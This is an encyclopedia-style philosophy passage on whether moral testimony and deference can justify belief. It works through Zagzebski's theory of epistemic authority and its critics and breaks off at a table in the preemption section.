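# Moral Testimony and Moral Authority: Whether Another's Word Can Justify a Moral Belief

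## Moral testimony, deference and authority

Moral testimony is an assertion that a moral claim is true, offered to someone else to believe. For example, a parent tells a child that hitting is wrong, or a friend says that a promise no longer binds. Philosophers disagree about whether an adult who simply trusts such an assertion has a justified belief, and about whether there is something wrong with her even if she does. The dispute belongs partly to ethics and partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

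The philosopher Alison Hills gives a much-discussed example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always liked meat, but lately she has noticed that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of working through them, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes this because she knows her friend is reliable and trustworthy. Many readers feel that something has gone wrong, even though nothing in the story suggests that the friend is mistaken or that Eleanor is gullible.

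Testimony and deference can occur separately. Eleanor could hear her friend's testimony and believe nothing. She defers when she believes the claim because her friend believes or asserts it, and not because she has judged the reasons for it. She could defer without any testimony if she saw her friend turn down the lamb at dinner, guessed why, and adopted the view on that ground alone. She could even defer about something she already believed. Fritz, in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, imagines a person who thinks factory-farmed meat is wrong and then meets a professional ethicist who agrees. The ethicist's sophistication dazzles this person so much that they stop thinking of their old reasons and hold the belief only because of the ethicist's opinion. But if Eleanor starts out sure that eating meat is fine and her friend's disagreement only leaves her less sure,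 or undecided, she has not deferred, because she has not adopted her friend's view.

Suppose instead that the friend argues that the animals suffer and that the pleasure of a meal does not outweigh their suffering. Eleanor thinks about this and finds it convincing. She has taken advice that offers reasons, and her belief now rests on the argument, so she would still hold it if she discovered that the friend had only been repeating something overheard. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) counts this sort of critical assessment as unobjectionable, and few people dispute this. The literature does not use the word "advice" consistently, though. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) also uses "moral advice" for cases in which a person just accepts a friend's verdict.

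Authority is more specific than deference. Eleanor might already be fairly confident that eating meat is wrong and count her friend's opinion as one more consideration in favour. Or she might have considerations of her own on both sides and set them all aside because she judges her friend better placed to get the answer right. She treats her friend as an epistemic authority, in the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski's sense, only in the second case. Authority of this kind involves no office and no power to give orders. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) defines an authority as someone whose belief gives a person a reason that replaces her other reasons on the question instead of being added to them, which Zagzebski calls preemption. Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, the book that sets out the theory, points out a further condition, that the reason does not depend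 on what the authority happens to believe. If the friend had concluded that eating meat is fine, Eleanor would have had the same sort of reason to believe that.

### Pure and impure deference

Now suppose that the friend reports only non-moral facts, such as how small the cages are, how the slaughterhouse works and what the farms do to the rivers. Eleanor believes these facts on the friend's word and then concludes for herself that eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Testimony*, Fletcher (2016) sees no problem with this, or with relying on someone else for the deterrent effect of the death penalty or the number of prisoners whom courts later exonerate. Such deference is impure, because the hearer takes only non-moral facts from the other person and draws the moral conclusion herself. In pure moral deference, Eleanor takes her friend's word on the moral question itself. She treats the friend as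 having what Sarah McGrath, quoted by Fletcher, calls "purely moral information that one lacks".

It is hard to tell when deference is purely moral because, Fletcher argues, the content of what someone says does not settle how the hearer uses it. Suppose Eleanor and her friend both think that if fish feel pain, eating them is wrong, and the friend is an expert on which animals feel pain. When the friend says "eating fish is wrong", Eleanor can infer that fish feel pain and then reach the moral conclusion for herself. She has learned a biological fact from a purely moral sentence. Or suppose she knows that her friend is a clear-headed hedonistic utilitarian, someone who thinks that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. Then Eleanor hears "eating meat is wrong" as a report about that balance. Fletcher suspects that many supposed examples of pure deference, including many that involve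 religious authorities, rely on background knowledge of this kind.

Eleanor's case tests pure deference only if she knows as much about farms as her friend does and takes her friend's word for the moral verdict. Fletcher borrows a stricter case from McGrath, in which a person has all the non-moral information about the death penalty that the other party has and no special reason to think her own judgment is impaired. After careful thought, she finds the death penalty permissible or cannot decide, then judges it impermissible solely because the other party says so.

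Fletcher thinks people outside philosophy very rarely rely on others' moral judgment, while Sliwa thinks doing so is quite ordinary. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to contribute more than Sara's. They may know that Tom's parents would be happy to pay and still not know whether the request is reasonable, so they ask a friend for a moral judgment. Some of the disagreement is over which words to count. Fairness is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like cruelty and courage. Fletcher confines his claims to thin terms such as "wrong" and "good", because it is unclear whether testimony in thick terms can be sorted into pure and impure at all. This restriction keeps his examples simple but excludes much of the moral conversation that Sliwa has in mind.

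### How testimony justifies a belief

A person learns almost everything she knows about history, distant places or her own date of birth from other people. Epistemologists have two standard accounts of how such beliefs are justified.

Reductionists, who usually trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. If Eleanor's friend tells her that the pharmacy is open, Eleanor is justified in believing it only if she has some reason, apart from the assertion itself, to think her friend is likely to be right, such as knowing that the friend has a good record or has just walked past the shop. They are called reductionists because they think justification by testimony reduces to justification by perception, memory and inference. Non-reductionists, who usually trace their view to Thomas Reid, hold that trust is the default. Eleanor may believe her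 friend unless she has a reason for doubt, such as a sign that the friend is joking or doesn't know enough about the subject. The two views differ most clearly when the speaker is a stranger about whom the hearer knows almost nothing.

Neither account mentions subject matter. The reductionist requires Eleanor to have independent grounds for thinking her friend reliable about right and wrong. An example from David Enoch, which Fritz reports, suggests what such grounds might look like. Enoch's feelings easily sway his judgment about whether a military action is permissible, while a colleague judges more carefully. On many past occasions the two disagreed at first and Enoch later came round to the colleague's view. Enoch used his own judgment to assemble this track record, much as anyone assembles a record of whose directions turn out to be good. The non-reductionist's condition is even easier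 to meet. If assertions as such carry a default entitlement to belief, then moral assertions do too, and Eleanor needs only the absence of grounds for doubt.

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends the No Difference Thesis, which holds that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit epistemic warrant (whatever justifies a belief). McShane argues that all the major theories of testimony, reductionist and non-reductionist, support the thesis, and then answers five attempts to undermine it. Because the thesis is only about what holds in principle, someone can accept it and still think that reliable speakers are scarcer or harder to recognise on moral questions than on bus times, or that widespread moral disagreement often gives a hearer grounds for doubt. Reductionist and non-reductionist theories both already allow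 for unreliable speakers and for doubt.

This argument relies on the generality of the theories, and a critic might fairly reply that philosophers built them with directions and weather reports in mind, so they may have overlooked an exception for morality. But the critic then has to name the feature of moral claims that blocks transmission. In her survey, Hills considers two candidates and finds neither convincing, although she is the best-known critic of moral deference. The first is that moral knowledge is a kind of know-how, like swimming, which a person does not learn by being told how. Some moral knowledge may well be like that, but "I should be kind, not patronising" is an ordinary proposition, and it is hard to see why no one could learn it from someone else. The second is that a person cannot understand a moral claim without access to the reasons that make it true. That seems false,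 since anyone can grasp "that remark was unkind" without seeing what was unkind about it. The No Difference Thesis therefore creates a presumption that moral testimony can justify belief, and those who think Eleanor's belief cannot be justified have to identify a relevant difference between moral and other testimony.

Sliwa reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that people seek a friend's moral judgment for the same reasons that a doctor asks a colleague to look at an X-ray. The doctor may badly want good news because the patient is her friend, or she may have seen too few X-rays of this type. Similarly, Susan wonders whether her friends are teasing a new girl in class or bullying her, and has good reason to distrust her own judgment because they are her friends. People also differ in moral experience, so someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to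 see that an arrangement is unfair. Hills's survey quotes a related case from Karen Jones, in which Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the crudest instances. When the women he knows call certain men sexist and he cannot see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

Peter and Susan already accept the relevant norm and need help applying it, whereas Eleanor may be acquiring a new one. Sliwa acknowledges this difference but doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of case. Eleanor's case partly supports that doubt, since it is not obvious whether Eleanor has learned a new principle about animals or learned that her old principle against needless cruelty applies to eating meat. Still, someone who accepts Peter's deference could consistently remain uneasy about Eleanor's.

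### Pessimism and optimism

The debate starts with this unease. Had Eleanor asked her friend, a physicist, why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, and believed the answer without being able to reconstruct it, no one would have found this odd. *Against Moral Deference* (Covaci 2019) similarly compares believing a professor about physics with believing an expert about capital punishment. In *Moral Testimony*, Curtis observes that people accept "a colleague told me" as a reason for thinking it is raining, but expect someone who gives that reason for a belief about eating meat to say more. McGrath calls the contrast a datum, and some philosophers have used it as evidence against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for people to know or fail to know.

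Fletcher distinguishes the claim that pure moral deference seems problematic from the claim that it seems more problematic than deference in many other domains. The distinction matters because deference about beauty can seem odd too, and so, Fletcher argues, can deference about what would be good for one's own life. If he is right, the explanation of why moral deference seems problematic may have little to do with morality in particular. He also insists on the word "seems", since a good explanation might show that nothing is wrong with such deference.

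Sliwa offers an explanation of that deflating kind. She describes Sam, who sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and telephones a friend to ask what he should do. Sam is appalling because he needed to ask, not because he made the call. In other cases, she argues, the problem is an ulterior motive or the fact that the question is controversial. Controversy seems the natural explanation in Eleanor's case. The boiling point of water is settled, so a fairer comparison would be a question that divides physicists, and it would also seem odd to take a side on that question because one reliable friend had taken it. This explains some of the oddness, though probably not all of it. Hills points out that people who balk at moral deference are not only unsure whether the other person is reliable. They also think it is important to work the question out for themselves, and doubts about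 reliability cannot explain that, because they apply just as much to one's own judgment.

Pessimists about moral deference think there is something distinctively wrong with it, and optimists think there is not. Fritz notes that few pessimists think relying on other people's moral views is always forbidden. Roger Crisp, who defends pessimism, treats the badness as pro tanto, meaning that it counts against deferring but other considerations can outweigh it. Both camps generally accept deference by children, and by adults who have good reason to think their own judgment is badly biased. Sliwa is an optimist. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that there is any distinctive puzzle about moral testimony and regards its legitimacy as a moral or political question as much as an epistemological one.

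Robert Hopkins distinguished two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony, and his names for them are still used. As Fletcher reports the distinction, unavailability pessimists hold that moral testimony does not make moral knowledge available to the hearer, so Eleanor does not gain knowledge from the conversation. Unusability pessimists allow that she may well have gained knowledge but hold that some further norm makes it unacceptable for her to use it. Most often, this norm is a requirement that she grasp for herself why eating meat is wrong, which is the core of Hills's own argument. Fletcher notes that Hopkins does not accept a description of unavailability as the epistemic complaint and unusability as the moral one.

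The No Difference Thesis bears only on unavailability. If McShane is right, Eleanor's belief about the animals can be as well justified as her belief about the pharmacy, but she may still have been wrong not to think the matter through herself. Nor does showing that she should have done her own thinking show that her belief lacks justification. Hills adds that even if knowledge in the strict sense could not pass from speaker to hearer, true or better-justified beliefs might, and those would be worth having. So an unavailability pessimist who wants to show that Eleanor has no reason to listen must also show that she can't gain such beliefs by listening.

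Zagzebski goes further than most optimists. In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski (2012) argues that anyone who reflects seriously on how to form beliefs is committed to believing some things on authority, and that this is compatible with autonomy. As Baril lays it out, the argument starts from the trust that people cannot help placing in their own faculties. Since other people's faculties are much the same, consistency requires some trust in them too. Some of those people qualify as authorities, on conditions that Zagzebski adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and some of these authorities are moral or religious. In chapter 8, she argues that her two general justifications for deference, one based on truth and the other on what survives a person's own reflection, apply to moral beliefs just as they do to any others. She grants that testimony cannot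 give someone moral understanding. But if Eleanor conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth about meat by believing her friend than by working it out alone, then on Zagzebski's view Eleanor should let her friend's belief take the place of her own reasons.

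## Zagzebski's two justifications for deferring

Zagzebski's argument for deference begins with a person thinking on her own. Eleanor wants true beliefs, and she uses her senses, memory and reasoning to get them. Suppose she doubts her memory of locking the back door. She can go and look, but then she relies on her eyes, and if she doubts her eyes, she can only look again or try the handle. She can check any one of her faculties against the others, but she has nothing else to check them all against. Philosophers call this the problem of epistemic circularity.

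Someone who thinks hard about circularity finds that she cannot have the justification she wants for her beliefs, which the philosopher William Alston called full reflective justification. As Baril sets out the argument, Zagzebski thinks the most rational response is to go on trusting one's faculties, now knowingly. This trust has three parts. Eleanor believes that her faculties will get her to the truth, feels trusting towards them, and treats them as if they will get her there. If she dropped the belief but went on acting as before, the parts would conflict. Zagzebski calls a felt conflict between mental states dissonance, and she bases her account of rationality on how people get rid of it. A man who believes he turned off the sprinklers and then hears them running gives up the belief without effort. On her account, being rational means doing better what people already do naturally, which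 includes using reflection to resolve the conflicts that do not resolve themselves.

Critics have resisted this account of rationality. Benton, in *Believing on Authority*, asks why continuing to trust something after finding no ground for the trust should count as doing better, when people normally think it less than rational to keep a belief without grounds. He also suggests that a person could simply ignore the conflict, as David Hume did when he left his philosophy for company and backgammon. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), finds five distinct arguments for self-trust in chapter 2 of Zagzebski's book. One of them rests on a general picture of rationality as restored harmony, which Fricker disputes. Zagzebski replies to her critics by conceding that a person might live with the dissonance and that she has no solution to scepticism, only reasons for thinking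 self-trust more rational than the alternatives. This may be enough for the argument about deference, because an opponent who refuses to trust other people's moral judgment normally trusts his own, and he has no better proof of its reliability than anyone else has. But Zagzebski's second justification for deferring depends more heavily on the idea of harmony.

Zagzebski argues from self-trust to trust in others by appealing to consistency. Eleanor can see that other normal adults want the truth as she does and have the same general powers for finding it. If she trusts those powers in herself and treats like cases alike, she has to trust them in other people too. In an earlier paper, Zagzebski (2009) called this a principle of trust, on which any reason a person has for trusting herself applies to many others. She is arguing against epistemic egoism, the view that another person's belief gives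 me no reason to share it, at least until I have established for myself that the person is reliable. She holds instead that someone's believing a claim always gives Eleanor some reason to believe it, and a stronger one if the person formed the belief conscientiously, but that other considerations may easily defeat that reason. Zagzebski compares this attitude to presuming people innocent until proven guilty.

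Baril objects to the step with an example in which you trust yourself because someone will give you a cupcake if you do. Joe's faculties are much like yours, but the cupcake gives you no reason to trust him. If Eleanor's reason for trusting herself is that doing so relieves dissonance, or that she can't help it, that reason seems to give her no more ground for trusting others than the cupcake does. The example shows that a reason for trusting yourself need not be a reason for trusting other people, but part of Zagzebski's conclusion remains. Once you really believe that your eyesight is reliable and that Joe's eyes are like yours, you cannot consistently deny that his are reliable, whatever first led you to believe it about your own. But if your belief about your own eyes was poorly founded, your belief about Joe's will be no better founded.

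The likeness between people is also open to doubt. Anderson (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Conscientious Belief*, accepts that most people are about equally good at looking out of a window and seeing that it is raining, but points out that they differ in aptitude and training on less mundane questions. If so, the egoist has to concede the point only for mundane questions, and moral questions are often not mundane. Yet Zagzebski's own next step depends on people being unequal. Eleanor and her friend must be alike enough for Eleanor to owe her some trust and different enough for the friend to do better. Both can be true, just as two people can have an ear for music and one of them a better ear. But a general presumption in everyone's favour does little to justify Eleanor in deferring on a moral question. She needs some ground for thinking that this friend judges such questions better than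 she does.

Zagzebski allows two ways of finding such a person. Eleanor may come to trust someone out of admiration, or she may judge that someone is more likely than she is to reach the truth. The judgment has to be conscientious, which for Zagzebski means that Eleanor uses her faculties as well as she can to reach the truth. Anderson sees a dilemma here. If being conscientious is easy, advising people to do it amounts to telling them to carry on as they are. If it is demanding, few people manage it often, and Eleanor will rarely have evidence that someone else has. People also misjudge their own efforts. A hard-working student may not know whether he did his best in an exam until the marks arrive, and people who fail like to assure themselves that they did their best. Anderson also wonders whether an authority must be more conscientious than the person who defers or might just have more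 evidence. In pure moral deference, extra evidence about farms is no help, so Eleanor has to think that her friend is better at the moral judgment itself.

### The two theses and their model

So far Eleanor has some reason to give weight to what her friend believes. To show that she should treat the friend as an authority, Zagzebski adapts Raz's account of political authority. According to Raz's normal justification thesis, which Keren quotes in full in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, the normal way to show that an official has authority over a citizen is to show that the citizen will probably comply better with the reasons he already has if he takes the official's directives as binding than if he tries to act on those reasons directly. For example, suppose a patient on several medicines already has reason to get well and to avoid side effects. If she will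 do better on both counts by following a doctor's schedule than by adjusting the doses herself, the doctor's instructions have authority for her.

Zagzebski puts forming beliefs in the place of acting on reasons, and she arrives at two theses. One can be called the truth justification. Another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am likelier to get a true belief, and to avoid a false one, by believing what she believes than by working the matter out for myself. The other can be called the reflection justification. Another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that believing what she believes is likelier to give me a belief that survives my own conscientious reflection than working the matter out would be. Zagzebski treats either as sufficient: when someone satisfies one of the two theses, I should let her belief replace my own reasons.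 (Keren disputes that last move, and thinks that greater trust in someone might call only for giving her belief more weight.)

Zagzebski thinks that even an epistemic egoist should accept the truth justification. This makes sense at least for a moderate egoist, who believes other people once his own faculties have shown them to be reliable, because the thesis relies on that same sort of judgment. The words about avoiding a false belief mark a separate aim, although Benton complains that they are redundant because a true belief cannot be false. Someone with no beliefs about the ethics of meat would avoid every false belief about it but would have no true ones either.

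Raz's thesis depends on how well the citizen is actually likely to do, whereas Zagzebski's theses depend on what I conscientiously judge. Suppose that Eleanor's friend is a poor judge of moral questions who has fooled everyone with a grave manner and borrowed opinions. Eleanor has been as careful as she can, and she judges that the friend is more likely to be right, just as she would have if the friend were wise. On either of Zagzebski's theses, she is justified in deferring to the friend.

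Benton finds the wording of the theses puzzling because it suggests that my judgment helps to make someone an authority. He would say that Eleanor reasonably believed her friend but that the friend had no authority. On his view, a person is authoritative about something if she knows it or is well placed to know it. So I can recognise you as an authority whom Jane should believe, even when I already know the answer and don't need to rely on you. Dougherty describes a similar everyday notion of authority as expertise, which people meet in the doctor's office or the classroom. It depends on the expert's beliefs being sufficiently likely to be true.

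Zagzebski also gives third-person versions of her theses, which replace my judgment that I would do better by believing the authority with the fact that I would. She regards these as a natural consequence of the first-person versions. If I can defend my deference to others by pointing to certain conditions, they can point to the same conditions to show me when I ought to defer. Benton replies that this does not follow, because someone can meet the first-person condition while trusting a person who is in fact less reliable than herself. He thinks the explanation runs in the opposite direction, and that I judge that someone can be an authority for me because I judge that she is an authority. He seems to be right. The first-person theses make better sense as an account of when it is reasonable to defer, given the information available to the person deferring. Eleanor, for example, can satisfy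 them and still be wrong about meat because her friend is wrong about it.

Keren argues that the truth justification is too weak even for that purpose, because it only compares two people. He imagines Al, who knows that he is very likely to get a question wrong and that Sue is only slightly less likely to. Deferring to Sue is the best Al can do if he must have a belief, but it does not justify the belief. If someone asked Al how he knew, he could hardly answer that his other methods were even worse. Keren points out that doing the best one can is tightly connected to being justified in the case of actions, but not beliefs, so Raz's condition for directives may be enough even though the truth justification is not.

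Zagzebski acknowledges in her book that the truth justification needs qualifications, because a putative authority may be more likely than I am to reach the truth and still not very likely to. Keren finds that she does not supply the missing condition. He proposes that the person who defers must be justified in believing that the authority has good reasons for her belief. This is a friendly amendment, but it matters a good deal in ethics. Someone might think that nearly everybody, herself included, is bad at judging what people owe to animals, and that her friend is slightly less bad. She should then leave the question open rather than adopt her friend's view. So Eleanor has to judge both that her friend is better placed than she is and that her friend is good at judging the question.

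### Another's belief and another's word

Both theses are about what the authority believes. Zagzebski sets them out in chapter 5 of her book and turns to testimony only in chapter 6. As Anderson notes, an authority as described in chapter 5 need not tell Eleanor anything or even know that she exists. Zagzebski is willing to count a thermometer or a satellite navigation system as an authority in this sense. Her reason is that someone who knows better than I do how to reach my ends already knew it before telling me anything.

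On Zagzebski's account, when the friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, the friend asks for Eleanor's trust and takes responsibility for asking, and Eleanor acquires expectations of her friend. Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues (2017), in *A Review of Linda Zagzebski's Epistemic Authority*, describe this arrangement as contractual and explain that Zagzebski therefore demands more conscientiousness in testimony than in forming beliefs generally. Eleanor also has to trust that her friend is sincere, which she need not do if she only observes what her friend believes. Zagzebski argues for a presumption of sincerity much as she argued for a presumption of accuracy. She reasons that I naturally say what I think unless I have a special reason not to, and that other people are basically like me.

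She then offers two theses about testimony. According to the first, a person's testimony has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that believing what she tells me is more likely to satisfy my desire to have true beliefs and avoid false ones than working it out myself. According to the second, it has authority if I conscientiously judge that the result of believing her will survive my reflection better than the result of working it out myself. Baril points out that "result" is deliberately ambiguous, so it can include consequences for my life as well as the belief I end up with.

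What a person says can differ from what they believe. Benton mentions a deceiver who means to tell me something false but, because he is mistaken about the facts, tells me the truth. I would do better to believe what he says than what he believes. In the more familiar case, the speaker's belief is the better guide. Suppose a general has come to think that a war is unjust but still defends it in public. If she is a good judge of such things, a colleague who reads her diary has better guidance than a citizen who hears her speeches.

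The moral case needs only the authority of belief. The question is whether Eleanor can be justified in thinking that eating meat is wrong because someone better placed thinks so, whether or not that person has told her. In practice she usually has to ask, because someone who turns down lamb may just dislike the taste. Zagzebski agrees with a critic, Benjamin McMyler, that authority in its most interesting sense involves more than the power to supply reasons of this kind, since people who accept another person's word submit to that person as nobody submits to a navigation system. This submission may explain part of the unease about Eleanor, but it doesn't make her friend any more likely to be right. If the friend's moral opinion gave Eleanor no good reason to share it, a sincere report of that opinion would not ordinarily give her one.

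### When truth and reflection come apart

Zagzebski includes a reflection justification because of circularity. Eleanor cannot compare her beliefs with the world directly. She can find out that something is wrong only when a belief conflicts with something else in her mind, such as a memory, an emotion or something that someone has told her. Her only ultimate test of a belief's truth is therefore whether it survives her conscientious reflection, now and in the future, as she has new experiences. Zagzebski says that when people believe something, they bet that future reasons will not overturn it.

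Orozco and King (2014), in *Conscientious Self-Reflection to the Rescue?*, argue that Zagzebski gives survival under reflection too large a role. They describe a physicist who designs her experiments carefully, repeats them many times and concludes that the Higgs boson exists. She never asks what her future self will think, yet her belief is rational. If she did ask, but a mental lapse made her misjudge the evidence badly and she believed in the particle only because she expected to believe in it later, her belief would be irrational. Zagzebski answers that she never required the physicist to ask this question, only to form her beliefs in a way that will survive reflection.

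Orozco and King anticipated that reading and object to it too. A belief that is rational on today's evidence may be overturned by new evidence next year, while one adopted for bad reasons may survive because better reasons turn up. It seems best to treat survival as a sign that a belief is true rather than as what makes it rational to hold now. But to use the reflection justification, Eleanor has to predict which beliefs will survive, and Anderson doubts that people can do this very accurately, since survival depends on evidence they have not yet seen.

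Moral beliefs can also be true and yet not survive reflection. Suppose a slaveholder in 1840 hears from a minister that slavery is wrong. The two men have often disagreed about debts and family quarrels, and the slaveholder has usually come to agree with the minister. He conscientiously judges that the minister is more likely than he is to be right about moral questions. The truth justification implies that he should believe slavery is wrong. But his income, most of his friendships and his respect for his dead father all depend on his thinking otherwise, and he can predict that he would give up the new belief within months. The minister therefore has no authority for him on this question under the reflection justification.

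Anderson's reading of the book helps explain this result. Zagzebski describes an authority as someone who helps me reach the beliefs I would reach on my own from the desires, emotions and convictions I already have. Anderson infers that I cannot rationally take someone as an authority if her outlook does not fit mine. That restriction is harmless for most purposes, but it rules out many of the people a slaveholder had most to learn from.

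Zagzebski can reply that either thesis is enough, so the truth justification gives the slaveholder a reason to defer. She can also reply that reflection which protects a man's income is not conscientious. Both replies have some force. But the truth justification depends on the slaveholder's judgment too, and a great many slaveholders would not have rated an abolitionist's moral judgment above their own. For them, neither thesis supplies a reason to defer. Zagzebski makes the difficulty worse when she says that a person can sometimes be confident that the future will not disconfirm a belief, particularly a moral or religious belief central to the self, and that each person must decide where to "hold the line". Following this advice shows integrity in a good person, but a slaveholder could follow it too.

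Baril describes a less dramatic way for the two justifications to diverge. Some people may best achieve inner harmony by relying on themselves in moral and religious matters, because understanding the reasons for those beliefs is an important part of living well. Eleanor, for example, could be sure that her friend is more likely to be right, but equally sure that a belief she cannot explain will bother her until she gives it up. The truth justification then favours believing her friend, while the reflection justification favours working the question out herself.

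False beliefs may also survive reflection. Suppose a girl grows up in a closed community whose elders teach that sisters must obey their brothers. They also teach her how to examine her conscience, including which doubts to treat as temptations and which complaints to put down to bitterness. As an adult she thinks the teaching over as carefully as she can, and it survives, as her training made likely. She can predict that the elders' beliefs will continue to survive her reflection, so the reflection justification supports deferring to them. The truth justification does too if she measures the elders' wisdom by the standards they gave her. Only the truth justification's third-person version, which depends on whether the elders really are likelier to be right, does not support deferring.

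The philosopher John Cottingham argued to Zagzebski that moral systems have developed through radical historical accidents, which should make people sceptical of using their own reflection to judge who is a trustworthy moral authority. She agreed that this was a serious problem, but answered that people can still identify some of the wisest persons who ever lived, among them Socrates and the Buddha, and that the traditions around such figures protect their insights against the accidents of each age. She also grants that when those in power lead a community's reflection, that reflection is strongly biased towards keeping them in power.

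Maslov (2022), in *Epistemic Autonomy, Authority and Trust*, defends Zagzebski's theory on the grounds that a person can reassess her trust after giving it. She can reflect on how the authority has behaved and where her admiration came from, and she can withdraw her trust if the authority has violated epistemic norms. This protects her against elders who lie or hide what they know. It protects her much less against elders who sincerely believe what they teach, because they also taught her what counts as a violation. To catch their mistake, she would probably need something from outside their influence, such as a long talk with a cousin who left.

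### The father who cannot believe his son is dead

In their 2017 review, Alex and colleagues test the link between survival and truth with a case that doesn't involve deference. A father receives a substantial body of information that his son has died in a war. He knows that he is psychologically incapable of believing it, so he can be certain that his belief that his son is alive will survive his reflection. If he wants harmony, he has to distrust and abandon everything that conflicts with that belief. Alex and colleagues do not blame him, but they say that his belief is plainly not justified. They object more generally that Zagzebski's account is too weakly connected with truth, because people can achieve harmony in more than one way and can protect any belief by changing enough of their other beliefs to suit it.

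The example can be changed so that it involves deference again. Suppose a second father can accept the news only while he is reading the army's letters. He hears of a medium who believes that every missing soldier is alive. He expects that her view will last in his mind and that whatever he concludes from the letters will not. If a belief survives as long as he will go on holding it without conflict, the reflection justification makes the medium an authority for him. The truth justification does not, provided that he can still see that the letters are better evidence.

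In her reply, *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) grants that there is more than one way to resolve a conflict among one's beliefs, but she denies that the father's way is conscientious. His faculties are giving him overwhelming evidence that his son is dead, and they will presumably do so forever, because the son will never return. To keep his belief, the father must continually make up reasons why sources he has always trusted, and each new source, are now mistaken. He is trying to maintain the belief come what may, whereas a conscientious person would be trying to believe what is true. If he cannot do otherwise, he cannot be conscientious about this question, and so he cannot be rational about it.

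She also answers the suggestion that her account gives reasons no role. She says a reason is whatever a conscientiously self-reflective person sees as indicating that a belief is true. It follows that a conscientious judgment can never go against the balance of the person's reasons.

In *Conscientiousness and Other Problems*, the reviewers (Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2018) question what "conscientious" means in this reply. If it means doing the best one can with one's faculties, they can stipulate that the father is doing his best, and his belief passes the test even though it is irrational. If it means meeting an objective standard, the father fails, but Zagzebski has not explained what the standard is. They add that she seems to need the first, subjective meaning elsewhere, for instance when she advises people who disagree to go with whatever they trust most when thinking conscientiously.

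Alex and colleagues raise a related problem about Zagzebski's classification of reasons. She separates first-person reasons, which are states of mind such as trust or an emotion, from third-person reasons, which are facts that anyone can examine, and she holds that the two kinds do not combine into one total. They ask what someone should believe when the two kinds of reasons conflict. The father arguably faces such a conflict between his feeling of certainty and the army's evidence.

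Zagzebski's reply does deal with the father as the reviewers first described him. He knows that he would believe his son was alive whether or not it was so. Anyone trying to get at the truth can see that surviving reflection is no evidence for a belief that would have survived even if it were false, so the father has no excuse for treating it as a sign that he is right. Surviving conscientious reflection is therefore a stricter requirement than fitting in with the rest of one's mind, and the charge that Zagzebski merely trusts harmony is too quick. But the requirement is this strict mainly because of the aim of truth, so the reflection justification offers Eleanor little that the truth justification does not already offer.

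The reply works less well against a father who does not know that his belief is immovable. He reads each letter, thinks he is weighing it fairly, and always finds some reason to suspect a clerk's error. He is doing his best but still reflects badly. Zagzebski can exclude him only by adopting the objective meaning of "conscientious". In that case Eleanor can't be certain by introspection that her judgment about her friend is conscientious either. That is tolerable, since people are seldom certain of such things, but it means that a sincere effort to reflect well does not by itself give anyone the justification Zagzebski describes.

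The slaveholder and the woman the elders raised are more like this second kind of father, but they are worse off, because Zagzebski's reply relies on evidence that keeps arriving. Every year that the son does not come home makes the father's belief harder to maintain. A person with a false moral belief gets no evidence this definite. He may hear protests from the people he harms, feel some sympathy for them, or learn what outsiders think of him, but his upbringing may have taught him to discount all of this. Zagzebski says that nobody can get away with living as a coherent paranoid, because the mind is not insulated from the social world. Yet slaveholding societies lasted for centuries, and they contained many people who reflected on their lives with some care.

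Relying on the truth justification alone does not completely avoid the problem. Enoch trusted his colleague about military action because he had so often come round to the colleague's view. He judged who had been right by his own later reflection, with no independent check like the one a traveller has when she follows directions and sees whether she arrives. Eleanor will have to assess her friend in much the same way, and if her reflection is skewed, her estimate of the friend's reliability will be too.

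## Whether an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

Suppose Eleanor has decided that her friend judges moral questions better than she does. Eleanor also has her own thoughts about eating meat. The animals on her uncle's farm always looked contented, but she has never forgotten being stuck behind a lorry full of pigs. According to Zagzebski's preemption thesis, once Eleanor learns what her friend believes about eating meat, that belief should replace these thoughts.

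In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) finds two demands in this: Eleanor should adopt her friend's view, and she should stop basing her belief on anything else. She could meet the first without the second by letting her friend's opinion outweigh her own reasons while still counting them. The total-evidence view recommends this, since it treats an authority's belief as strong evidence to be weighed with all the rest.

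### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument for preemption comes from Raz. In his example, which Keren sets out, a man has to decide whether to sell some shares, and all he knows about a financial expert is that she is more likely than he is to decide correctly. If he always does what she says, he will make mistakes only as often as she does. If he gives his own judgment enough weight that he sometimes overrules her, he will do better than he would alone but worse than she does, because each time he overrules her he follows the less reliable judgment. Zagzebski thinks the same holds for beliefs.

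A numerical example makes the argument easier to assess. Ruth, who deals in old coins, and her apprentice, Daniel, each judge whether a coin is genuine, and a laboratory later settles the question. Ruth is right 90% of the time and Daniel 70%. Their errors are independent, so Ruth is no more likely to be wrong about a coin when Daniel is wrong about it. Half the coins are forgeries, and Ruth and Daniel are each as accurate with forgeries as with genuine coins.

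If Daniel always accepts Ruth's verdict, he will judge 90 coins in 100 correctly. Now suppose that he overrules her in a random half of their disagreements. They both judge 63 coins correctly and disagree on 34, of which Ruth judges 27 correctly and Daniel 7. Daniel will then get 17 of those 34 right, for a total of 80.

Raz is correct, then, that Daniel does worse by overruling Ruth in this way. But Daniel has in effect been tossing a coin to decide when to overrule her. Those who favour weighing all the evidence recommend instead that he work out how likely Ruth is to be right, given both her verdict and his.

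| | Coins in 100 | Ruth is right about | Confidence her verdict deserves | Confidence under preemption |
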